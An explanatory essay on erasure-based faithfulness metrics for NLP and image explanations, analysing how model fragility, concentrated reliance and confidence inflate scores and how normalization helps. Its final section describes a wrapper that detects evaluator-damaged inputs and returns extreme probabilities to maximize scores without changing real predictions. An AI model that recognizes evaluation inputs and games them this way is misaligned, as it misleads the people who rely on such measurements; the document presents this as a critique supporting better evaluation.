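# Do erasure-based faithfulness metrics reward models for being brittle?

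## What erasure metrics measure and what "brittle" can mean

Erasure-based faithfulness metrics score explanations of machine-learning predictions. An evaluator deletes or masks the parts of an input that an explanation ranks as important, runs the model again and records how much its output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. Researchers designed the metrics mainly to compare explanation methods, but they also use them to argue that one model yields more faithful explanations than another. But the size of the change also depends on the model. A model whose predictions collapse whenever part of the input is missing will produce large changes too.

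*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. It separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) points out that a complete copy of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to any reader. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) still describes it as a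 shared but incompletely specified requirement, which each metric completes in its own way.

The explanations discussed here are mostly feature attributions, which score each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, for its contribution to the prediction. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the language-model versions in these terms. Lyu and colleagues use the example review "This movie is great. I love it." Suppose a sentiment classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks "great" first, "love" second and "movie" third. An erasure metric tests that ranking by removing the words.

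### Scores for text

The most common formulas come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used those human markings to measure plausibility and proposed two further scores for faithfulness. Write p(x) for the probability of the class that the model predicts from the full input x, and R for the words ranked most important. Then:

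comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the important words should lower the model's confidence. Lower sufficiency is better because the important words should be enough on their own to maintain that confidence. If deleting "great" and "love" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. Either score is negative when the model becomes more confident after the deletion.

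Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses S = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R alone)), then rescales it to (S − S₀)/(1 − S₀), where S₀ is the value of S for a zeroed-out input. The rescaling is meant to make comparisons between models and tasks fairer.

Both scores require a decision about how many words to remove. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids a single cut-off by averaging over many:

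AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of p(x) − p(x without the top i features)

In the example, suppose the probability falls to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.45 after one, two and three deletions. The drops are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.50, so AOPC is their average, 0.35. A higher score is better when the evaluator removes the most important features first. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses this form and obtains sufficiency by removing the least important features first, in which case a lower score is better. The score also depends on which steps are counted. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and count the untouched input as an extra step with a drop of zero. Adding that extra step to the example would lower AOPC from 0.35 to 0.26.

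The decision-flip fraction depends only on the predicted class, not its probability. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased items from the top of a ranking downward until the model's decision changed. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, report the average fraction of words that must be erased to flip the decision, where lower is better. If the prediction for the review turns negative at the third deletion, the fraction is three words out of seven, or 0.43.

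"Removal" covers several operations. If the model reads sequences, the evaluator can delete the word and close the gap. A logistic regression has a fixed number of inputs, so *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) proposes, as one option, replacing the word's numerical representation with zeros. Edin and colleagues substitute a mask token, a placeholder symbol in the model's vocabulary, and use the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. Serrano and Smith zero out attention weights inside the network, which control how much each word or sentence contributes to the final representation. They then rescale the remaining weights, because otherwise the representation would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

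### Scores for images

AOPC was first used on images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues divided each picture into nine-by-nine-pixel squares and replaced them with random values, starting with the squares that a heatmap marked as most relevant. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16 per cent of the picture.

Deletion and Insertion, two scores from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), measure the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed or added. For Deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance, and a small area is good because the probability fell early. For Insertion, the evaluator adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a large area is good. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that Deletion rewards maps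 that pick out small regions sharply, while Insertion rewards more diffuse ones. The paper prefers Deletion because that score tests the model close to the real image.

The choice of filler also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues started Insertion from a blurred image but used a constant value for Deletion, because there "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Blurring a small region did not help, since a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surrounding image.

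### The inference and its premises

All these scores test an attribution's claim that some features mattered more than others. If the claim is right, removing the more important features should change the prediction, and removing the rest should not. The test requires no human judgement of what a good explanation looks like, and it works on wrong predictions as well as right ones.

An erasure metric measures faithfulness only if the prediction changes because evidence was lost, not because the input became strange. "This movie is. I it." lacks two positive words, but it is also ungrammatical, and either change could lower the model's confidence. Lyu and colleagues consider the problem worse for text than for images, since losing a word can make a sentence meaningless while losing a pixel hardly alters a picture. But masking can also mislead image classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that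 an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier, in which case the mask has added evidence. A systematic shift in predictions caused by the mask or blank itself is called missingness bias.

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), an image benchmark that Lyu and colleagues discuss, provides some evidence that the strangeness of erased inputs matters. ROAR removes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test data, then retrains the classifier. Accuracy stayed decent even with 90 per cent of the pixels gone, so much of the collapse in ordinary deletion tests may reflect unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is inconclusive because the retrained network is no longer the model being explained and may have learned to use whatever pixels were left.

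Another premise is that features contribute independently, which fails when evidence is redundant. If "great" and "love" are each enough for a positive prediction, an explanation that selects only "great" has excellent sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In 84 to 90 per cent of Serrano and Smith's test documents, depending on the dataset, their main model kept its original decision whether they erased the item with the highest attention weight or a random item. They attribute this partly to documents in which several sentences point to the same answer. When evidence is redundant, a poor score is weak evidence against the explanation.

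### Three kinds of brittleness

Critics who call a model brittle may mean any of three properties, and these do not have to occur together.

Deletion fragility is a tendency for predictions to change when features go missing, even features that carry little evidence. Imagine a sentiment classifier that draws on every word of a review but switches to "negative" whenever a mask token appears. It does not depend on a few words, and rewording the review without a mask leaves its answer alone. (Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, uses "fragility" more narrowly, for a response that appears while two inputs are only partly revealed although the complete inputs produce almost the same output.)

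Concentrated reliance is dependence on a few features. A lending model that refuses everyone with an income under $20,000 relies on a single field. If an applicant earns $5,000, blanking any other field doesn't change the refusal, and neither does a small change to any figure, including income. Relying on few features is not in itself a defect, and for some purposes it is an advantage.

Adversarial vulnerability is susceptibility to small input changes chosen to cause an error. Consider a linear image classifier that adds up 10,000 pixel values, all between −0.9 and 0.9 with grey at zero, using weights of plus or minus 0.01. Suppose an image scores 5 and the label changes if the score falls below zero. Shifting every pixel by 0.06 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 6 and flips the label. Replacing any 100 pixels of the original image with grey lowers the score by less than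 1, which leaves the label unchanged. Samek and colleagues drew the same contrast between adversarial changes, which move the whole image slightly in a very particular direction, and their own test, which looks for regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction.

Adversarial robustness, the resistance to such chosen changes, therefore does not guarantee resistance to deletion.

### Four routes to a higher score

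Suppose researchers train a model in a new way and its erasure scores improve. Four things could have happened, singly or in combination:

- Better match: the explanation now ranks features more nearly in the order in which the model uses them. Only this is an improvement in faithfulness.
- Concentrated reliance: the model now depends on fewer features, so removing the top few costs it more. The explanation may have been just as accurate before.
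- Deletion fragility: the model now reacts more strongly to missing input of any kind.
- Changed confidence: the model's probabilities have become more or less extreme, while its decisions and its use of the features stay the same.

A classifier's confidence can change its erasure scores even when its decisions stay the same. Suppose two words each add 1 to the classifier's internal score and nothing else in the sentence affects it. The usual logistic function turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.38 if the evaluator removes both words and 0.15 if it removes one. Doubling every internal score leaves every decision, every ranking of words and the decision-flip fraction unchanged, but comprehensiveness rises to 0.48 for both words and falls to 0.10 for one. Confidence can also move Deletion and AOPC in opposite directions. A less confident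 model starts its deletion curve lower, which tends to shrink the area under the curve and improve the Deletion score, but also limits AOPC, which can't exceed the starting probability.

Concentrated reliance and deletion fragility also tend to produce different scores. A model that relies on only one word keeps its prediction when only that word remains, so it scores well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A fragile model tends to score badly on sufficiency, because keeping only the top few words removes nearly everything else. Better comprehensiveness with worse sufficiency is therefore a warning sign of fragility, but not proof of it.

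A more direct check is the random-deletion baseline, the score from removing the same number of features in random order. DeYoung and colleagues report it for each of their datasets because the metrics "depend on the underlying model". Random comprehensiveness was about zero for their classifier of yes/no questions and 0.081 for their classifier of logical relations between sentences. The texts and architectures also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to fragility alone, but it does show that the zero point of the scale varies between classifiers.

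### Comparing explanations and comparing models

How much these routes matter depends on what the evaluator compares. A within-model comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only the explanation method, as DeYoung and colleagues did with the sentence-relation classifier. Comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs), 0.180 for a gradient method, 0.105 for attention weights and 0.081 for random order. All four figures come from the same classifier with the same level of confidence, so differences between models cannot explain LIME's lead.

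Comparing rankings is more reliable, but it still has problems. Different rankings produce different damaged sentences, and some may be stranger than others. LIME also learns from altered inputs, which makes it similar to what the metric measures. Lyu and colleagues object that deletion tests implicitly treat perturbation-based explanations as the ground truth. The two ERASER scores also gave conflicting results for attention, which did slightly better than random order on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

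A cross-model comparison fixes the explanation method and changes the model, so all four routes are open at once. Samek and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. They held their classifiers fixed in the main experiment, but in a final one they tracked AOPC over the training of a single network. AOPC rose with accuracy, and they suggested that heatmap quality might help to assess networks, at least those of the same design. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models, even though the best attainable score differs from one model to another. Edin and colleagues also suspect that decision-flip metrics mislead in a similar way, since a model that uses fewer features needs fewer deletions before its decision flips.

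Chrysostomou and Aletras added a training objective that pushes a language model's attention towards words that a keyword extractor considers important. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, the fraction of words that had to be deleted to flip a decision fell from .25 to .14 when attention weights supplied the ranking. Across five datasets and four attribution methods, the fraction fell significantly in 19 of 20 cases, and they concluded that their models give more faithful explanations. That may be right, but a model that had come to rely on fewer words, or had become easier to upset by deletion, would produce the same pattern. The main results give one random-order figure per dataset (.51 for the clinical trials) rather than one per model, so they cannot rule out greater fragility. Chrysostomou and Aletras also ran a test that does not depend on flips, training new classifiers on only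 the words that each explanation selected. In that test the new objective brought a significant gain on two of the five datasets, but not on the clinical trials, where the flip fraction had fallen by almost half.

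## Small worked models and normalized scores

Cross-model comparisons are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows exactly how a trained language model uses its input. Edin and colleagues avoided this problem by defining four models small enough to solve by hand. Each takes four features, x₁ to x₄, which are either present (1) or absent (0), and outputs 1 when all four are present. Deleting a feature sets it to 0 without introducing mask tokens or broken grammar, so any difference in score comes from how the models combine their features. Below, the output represents the probability of the predicted class, and the decision changes when it falls below 0.5.

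### Two linear models

Two of the models add up weighted features:

spread-out model: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

concentrated model: 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Each weight is the feature's true contribution, so the weights determine the correct ranking. In the table, AOPC is comprehensiveness when the most important features are removed first and sufficiency when the least important are removed first.

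| Model and deletion order | Output after each deletion | Drop after each deletion | AOPC | Flips at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out, most important first (x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Spread-out, least important first (x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Concentrated, most important first (x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁) | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 1 |
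| Concentrated, least important first (x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃) | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 | 4 |

The concentrated model has better comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75), better sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50) and an earlier flip. Both explanations are exactly right, so the whole advantage comes from the model's concentrated reliance on a few features. Edin and colleagues would measure that concentration separately, using the entropy of the attribution scores, which is low when a few features hold most of the total.

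Fragility under random deletion does not explain this result. Deleting features in random order removes, on average, a quarter of the output at each step in either model. The expected cumulative drops are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so random AOPC is 0.625 for both. Subtracting that baseline leaves a margin of 0.275 for the concentrated model and 0.125 for the spread-out one, so the subtraction does not correct for concentrated reliance.

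### The OR and AND models

The other two models combine features in pairs:

OR model: 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

In the OR model, a bracket equals 1 if either or both of its features are present, as when two sentences of a review make the same complaint. In the AND model, a bracket equals 1 only if both features are present, as the meaning of "not good" depends on both words. The weights no longer give each feature's contribution, so Edin and colleagues searched all 24 deletion orders for the highest and lowest AOPC. The highest is the best comprehensiveness any explanation could reach, and the lowest is the best sufficiency.

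| Model and deletion order | Output after each deletion | Drop after each deletion | AOPC | Flips at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OR, lowest (x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂) | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 | 4 |
| AND, highest (x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄) | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 1 |
| AND, lowest (x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂) | 0.7, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 | 3 |

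The AND model is easy to break, and it scores far better on comprehensiveness than the OR model (0.925 against 0.60). Its prediction also flips after one deletion instead of two. It does worse on sufficiency, as fragile models tend to (0.65 against 0.325, where lower is better). An evaluator who reported only comprehensiveness and flips would conclude that the AND model has the more faithful explanations. Even the worst possible ranking of the AND model's features has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than the best possible ranking can achieve on the OR model.

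Random deletion is enough to produce most of the AND model's high score. After one, two, three and four random deletions, the chance that both members of a given pair are deleted is 0, 1/6, 1/2 and 1. The OR model loses a pair's contribution only when both are deleted, so its expected drops equal these probabilities and average about 0.417. The AND model loses the contribution as soon as either is deleted, so its expected drops are 1/2, 5/6, 1 and 1, which average about 0.833. Random deletion therefore produces 90 per cent of the AND model's best score, against 69 per cent for the OR model.

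The ranking of the two models reverses when they are scored by their margin over random order, which is about 0.183 for OR and 0.092 for AND. This doesn't make the OR model's explanation more faithful either, because both margins come from the best available order, just as the two linear margins come from exactly correct attributions. The margin measures how much deletion order matters in a given model, which is useful to know but is still a property of the model.

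For some models, the explanation has no effect on the score. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all four features are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting any feature reduces the output to zero, where it stays, so all 24 deletion orders have drops of 1, 1, 1 and 1 and an AOPC of 1. Every explanation therefore gets perfect comprehensiveness and flips the decision at the first deletion. Sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible value, and the margin over random is zero. If the model instead outputs 1 as long as any feature remains, the drops are 0, 0, 0 and 1 in every order, and AOPC is 0.25. The four features matter equally in both models, so an explanation that gives them equal scores is right for both, but the first model's comprehensiveness is four times the second's.

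### Rescaling between the worst and best orders

Edin and colleagues' remedy is normalized AOPC, which places each score between the lowest and highest values attainable for that model and that input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The four toy models have ranges of 0.50 to 0.75 (spread-out), 0.35 to 0.90 (concentrated), 0.325 to 0.60 (OR) and 0.65 to 0.925 (AND). After rescaling, the best order for each model has a comprehensiveness of 1 and the worst has 0. For sufficiency, 0 is the ideal.

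This formula follows the paper's pseudocode. The printed equation subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator instead of the lowest, which would give the best order a score of 0 and the worst a score of −1. Edin and colleagues left the equation unchanged in the version published in July 2025, but it is probably a misprint, because their reported normalized scores are positive.

The exact version of the method tries every order. With N features there are N! of them, or about 479 million for a twelve-word text, and Edin and colleagues used it only on texts of up to twelve words. (The search could be cheaper. A model's output depends on which words are missing and not on the order in which they went, and twelve words have only 4,096 subsets. But that number doubles with each extra word, so long texts would remain out of reach.)

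For longer texts they used beam search, adapted from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). The search starts with no deletions. At each step it extends every partial order it has kept by each remaining feature, runs the model on the result and adds the new drop to that order's running total. It then keeps the B partial orders with the highest totals. Once every feature is deleted, the highest total divided by N estimates the upper limit. A second run that keeps the lowest totals estimates the lower limit.

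If the beam is too narrow, the search can miss the true limit. In the OR model, no single deletion has any effect, so all four first steps tie. A search with B = 1 that happens to start by deleting x₃ will delete x₄ next and finish with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ would then have a normalized score of about 3.7, although the maximum should be 1. With B = 3, the search keeps at least one order that starts with x₁ or x₂, and it finds the true limit. Edin and colleagues guard against such errors by doubling B until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough on four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. They suspect, but did not test, that some of its words must be deleted together to change the prediction, as in the OR model.

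Plain AOPC needs N runs of the model, and the beam version needs about B × N². With a beam of 5 and the 110-million-parameter language model BERT, the beam version took around a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text on one high-end graphics processor. An evaluator can find the limits once for each model and dataset and reuse them for every explanation method.

### What changed on real classifiers

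Edin and colleagues applied the method to twelve publicly available text classifiers and eight attribution methods. They computed exact limits for six sentiment classifiers on 339 short Yelp reviews, with a median length of five words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the upper limit for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model. Because the two models differ in both architecture and training data, this comparison doesn't establish why their limits differ.

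They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare rankings before and after normalization. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
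| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence relations) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| AG-News (news) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models did not change. On the three sentiment datasets, the comprehensiveness rankings of models changed little, while the sufficiency rankings changed substantially. The lowest figure, 0.25 on AG-News, means agreement on about five pairs in eight, but it is based on just three classifiers. The results support Edin and colleagues' advice to normalize before comparing models, but they do not imply that most published comparisons would reverse.

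The ranking of methods changed, even though all the scores come from the same model, because it depends on averages over many texts, and each text has its own limits. Normalization never changes which of two explanations scores higher on a single text. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a positive rescaling and shift cannot reorder explanations if it depends only on the model and the input. But suppose method P scores 0.05 higher than method Q on a text whose range is 0.1 wide, and 0.10 lower on a text whose range is 0.5 wide. P's raw average is 0.025 lower than Q's. After normalization, the differences become 0.5 in P's favor and 0.2 in Q's, so P's average is 0.15 higher. Edin and colleagues conclude that within-model comparisons probably don't need normalizing, but say that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure.

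### What normalization leaves unsolved

Normalization is undefined when the limits coincide, as they do for the model that needs all four features, where the formula gives 0/0. An evaluator could leave such inputs out, but would then judge a fragile model only on the inputs where it is least fragile.

Normalization also causes trouble when the range is merely narrow. For the model 0.99(all four features present) + 0.01x₁, AOPC ranges from 0.9925 when x₁ is removed last to 1 when it is removed first. Normalization stretches this 0.0075 difference over the whole scale, so an explanation that ranks x₁ last gets 0, although the model's output depends almost entirely on all four features together.

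Normalization fixes the scores of the best and worst orders, but not the average score of a random order. That average is 0.5 in the linear models, (0.417 − 0.325)/0.275, or one third, in the OR model, and (0.833 − 0.65)/0.275, or two thirds, in the AND model. An attribution method that ranked features at random would therefore appear twice as faithful on the AND model, which breaks more easily, as on the OR model.

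In longer texts, the bias shrinks in the lowest and highest possible scores but remains in the scores between them. Suppose only two words in a 100-word text matter. AOPC can range from 0.01 to 0.99 if either word is enough (the OR case), and from 0.02 to 1 if the model needs both (the AND case). These ranges are nearly the same, which fits Edin and colleagues' finding that normalization changes less in longer texts. Deleting words in random order still scores about 0.34 on average in the OR case and 0.67 in the AND case, and rescaling these scores to each model's range gives one third and two thirds.

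This matters for one of Edin and colleagues' own results. On the longer Yelp reviews, all eight attribution methods had much higher normalized comprehensiveness for BERT than for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. For the best method, DecompX, the scores were 0.75 and 0.44. They suggest that RoBERTa violates assumptions that attribution methods share, such as the independence of features. They may be right, but random order might also normalize to a higher value for BERT, in which case some of the gap would again be due to fragility. None of the eight methods was a random ranking, so the published scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Some other metrics subtract a random baseline to separate them.

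The best deletion order also may not be the most faithful explanation. Shapley values, an attribution rule from game theory, average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. In both the OR and the AND model, they are 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄, which gives the deletion order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. That order is optimal for the OR model. In the AND model it produces drops of 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.85 and a normalized score of 0.73. The AND model therefore has a higher raw score than the OR model (0.85 to 0.60) but a lower normalized score (0.73 to 1).

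The AND model loses points because the best order deletes x₃ before x₂. But x₂ is no less important to the original prediction than x₁. It comes after x₃ only because deleting it has no effect once x₁ is gone. A single list of importance scores cannot express this dependence on what has already been deleted, so a normalized score below 1 may reflect that limitation rather than a mistake about the model.

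Zhou and Shah, by contrast, recommend using the optimum itself as an explanation. They observe that a search can find the explanation that maximizes any such metric, and in their tests the result performed comparably to or better than existing explainers such as LIME. On their view, the best deletion order is a sensible standard. Normalized AOPC measures how close an explanation comes to that optimum, but for anyone who wants importance scores to mean something like Shapley values, this need not be the same as faithfulness.

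### Rescaling by the empty input

An earlier, simpler correction comes from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020). The paper used different classifiers to score the same passages, which people had marked as evidence in six text datasets. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier overall, yet on five of the six datasets the human evidence had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models. Comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, between 0.3 and 0.5, and very low for the simpler models. Some of this may reflect real differences in how the classifiers use the marked words, but Carton and colleagues warn against comparing such scores across models without care.

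Their correction uses the "null difference", the fall in the predicted class's probability when the model receives an empty input:

null difference = p(x) − p(empty input), or 0 if that is negative

Normalized comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness divided by the null difference. Normalized sufficiency has the same form as the reversed and rescaled score described earlier: it is 1 minus the ratio of the ordinary sufficiency drop to the null difference. Both scores are clipped to between 0 and 1. The calculation needs at most one extra model run per input, compared with tens of thousands for a beam search on a 100-word text.

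Dividing by the null difference corrects for a model's default answer. One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments, some of which contain personal attacks. Annotators marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one.", so its rationale was empty. Because the classifier already predicts "no attack" for an empty input, this rationale had an almost perfect sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Normalization made sufficiency much lower for the no-attack class as a whole, because the marked words were barely more informative than no words. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, evidence for refuted claims had scored higher on comprehensiveness than evidence for supported claims. Normalization removed most of that gap, which suggests that the gap came from the classifier's bias. On two other datasets, the difference between classes remained.

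The correction has no effect on the toy models. They all output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so the null difference is 1 and the AND model keeps its lead of 0.925 to 0.60. Two other methods also leave the scores unchanged. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original confidence, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) rescales each deletion curve between its values for the clean and the fully perturbed input. These methods adjust the two ends of the curve, but the AND and OR models differ in how quickly the output falls between those ends.

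An example from Carton and colleagues shows the same pattern as the AND model. One sentence describes a man who "sits" on a couch, another describes him "laying" down, and the annotators marked the two verbs as the evidence for a contradiction. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, but sufficiency was 0.002 on a scale where 1 is best. Carton and colleagues attribute this to a classifier that had not learned that the two verbs conflict. The null difference never exceeds 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the comprehensiveness or raise the sufficiency.

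The null difference also does not fully correct for confidence. In the earlier classifier, two words each add 1 to the internal score, and removing one gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.39. If every internal score doubles, it falls to 0.21, although the classifier makes the same decisions for the same reasons. Normalized AOPC is undefined for this classifier because the two words are interchangeable. If one word added more to the internal score than the other, the correct order would score 1 at any level of confidence.

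Carton and colleagues also tracked their normalized scores while RoBERTa was training. Accuracy settled after one pass through the data, but the scores kept changing, and the highest comprehensiveness did not always coincide with the highest accuracy. Most of the changes were modest, though the researchers note that they could still decide a close comparison between two models.

### The comparisons that nobody has rerun

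Edin and colleagues question eleven studies, several of which trained models for robustness or interpretability and then reported better AOPC scores. They showed that such comparisons can mislead, but they did not retest those models to check whether these particular comparisons did. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed normalized AOPC for the robustness-trained models.

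Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) come closest to a rerun in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. They used three robustness methods to train classifiers that assign diagnostic codes to hospital records, and they criticized two earlier studies for comparing AOPC across models. But their own faithfulness scores divide each drop in confidence by the original confidence and average the results over about 100 deletions, which adjusts for different starting probabilities but not for fragility or concentrated reliance.

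Edin, Borgholt and colleagues also used entropy to check whether models relied on only a few features. For one gradient-based attribution method, entropy was 0.74 for the ordinary model, 0.74 for a model trained to have small gradients, and 0.73 for one trained to predict from as few words as possible. They called the result inconclusive because other changes in the attribution scores could have raised entropy even as a model used fewer features.

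Newer papers have been slow to adopt the correction. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) compares robustness-trained models using comprehensiveness, defined as the unnormalized drop in the prediction. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score it calls NAOPC for six language models, citing Edin and colleagues, but describes it as the average drop across deletion steps, which is the formula for ordinary AOPC.

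## A wrapper that raises scores without changing predictions or explanations

The easily broken toy models had good comprehensiveness scores but poor sufficiency scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) describes models that avoid the poor sufficiency scores. Each is an ordinary text classifier inside a wrapper, a layer of software that intercepts every input. The wrapper passes intact texts to the classifier, so the predictions and explanations stay almost the same. It changes the output only for the damaged texts that an evaluator creates to compute an erasure score.

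### How the wrapper works

The wrapper depends on a detector, a second classifier that recognizes whether a text is intact and, if not, which part is missing. Hsia and colleagues train a new detector for each pair of model and explanation method. They make two cut versions of every training text, one with only the words the method ranked highest and one with everything else. They label each cut version with its type and the class the model predicted for the full text. With K classes, the detector therefore chooses among 2K + 1 cases, or five for a classifier of positive and negative reviews.

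The wrapper's output depends on the detected case:

- Original text: the classifier's own probabilities, unchanged.
- Explanation only, for class y: a probability of 1 for y and 0 for every other class.
- Explanation removed, for class y: a probability of 0 for y and 1 for another class.

Hsia and colleagues illustrate this with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier gives it a 0.7 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects "like", "acting", "is" and "great". The probability is 0.8 for those four words alone and 0.4 for the remaining words, "I this movie. The". The wrapper replaces 0.8 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7.

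The paper reverses the usual sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and the figures below use that convention. In the example, sufficiency rises from 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

### The highest attainable scores

Let c be the classifier's confidence in its prediction for the original text, and R the words in the explanation. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, c sets the range of both scores:

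comprehensiveness = c − p(x without R), which lies between c − 1 and c

sufficiency = p(R alone) − c, which lies between −c and 1 − c

With a perfect detector, the wrapper reaches both upper limits, c and 1 − c. Adding the two scores cancels c:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = p(R alone) − p(x without R)

The sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. The wrapper reaches that maximum for any explanation, as long as the detector recognizes the cuts. The original confidence only determines how the total divides between the two scores. A classifier that is 99 per cent confident can score at most 0.99 on comprehensiveness and 0.01 on sufficiency.

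### Results on the ERASER datasets

Hsia and colleagues used BERT for both the classifiers and the detectors, and tested them on five of the ERASER datasets. The explanation was always the top 10 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words). They ranked tokens with three attribution methods: attention, LIME and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients between a blank input and the real one. For comparison, they also highlighted tokens at random. The table gives their results for Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes/no questions).

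| Dataset and explanation | Comprehensiveness, before and after wrapping | Sufficiency, before and after | Sum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18, 0.89 | −0.11, −0.09 | 0.07, 0.80 |
| Movies, Integrated Gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | −0.08, −0.09 | 0.18, 0.74 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.37, 0.82 |
| Movies, random | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.06, 0.12 | −0.05, 0.77 |
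| BoolQ, attention | 0.05, 0.59 | −0.01, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.75 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.04, 0.98 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09, 0.73 | 0.08, 0.26 | 0.16, 1.00 |
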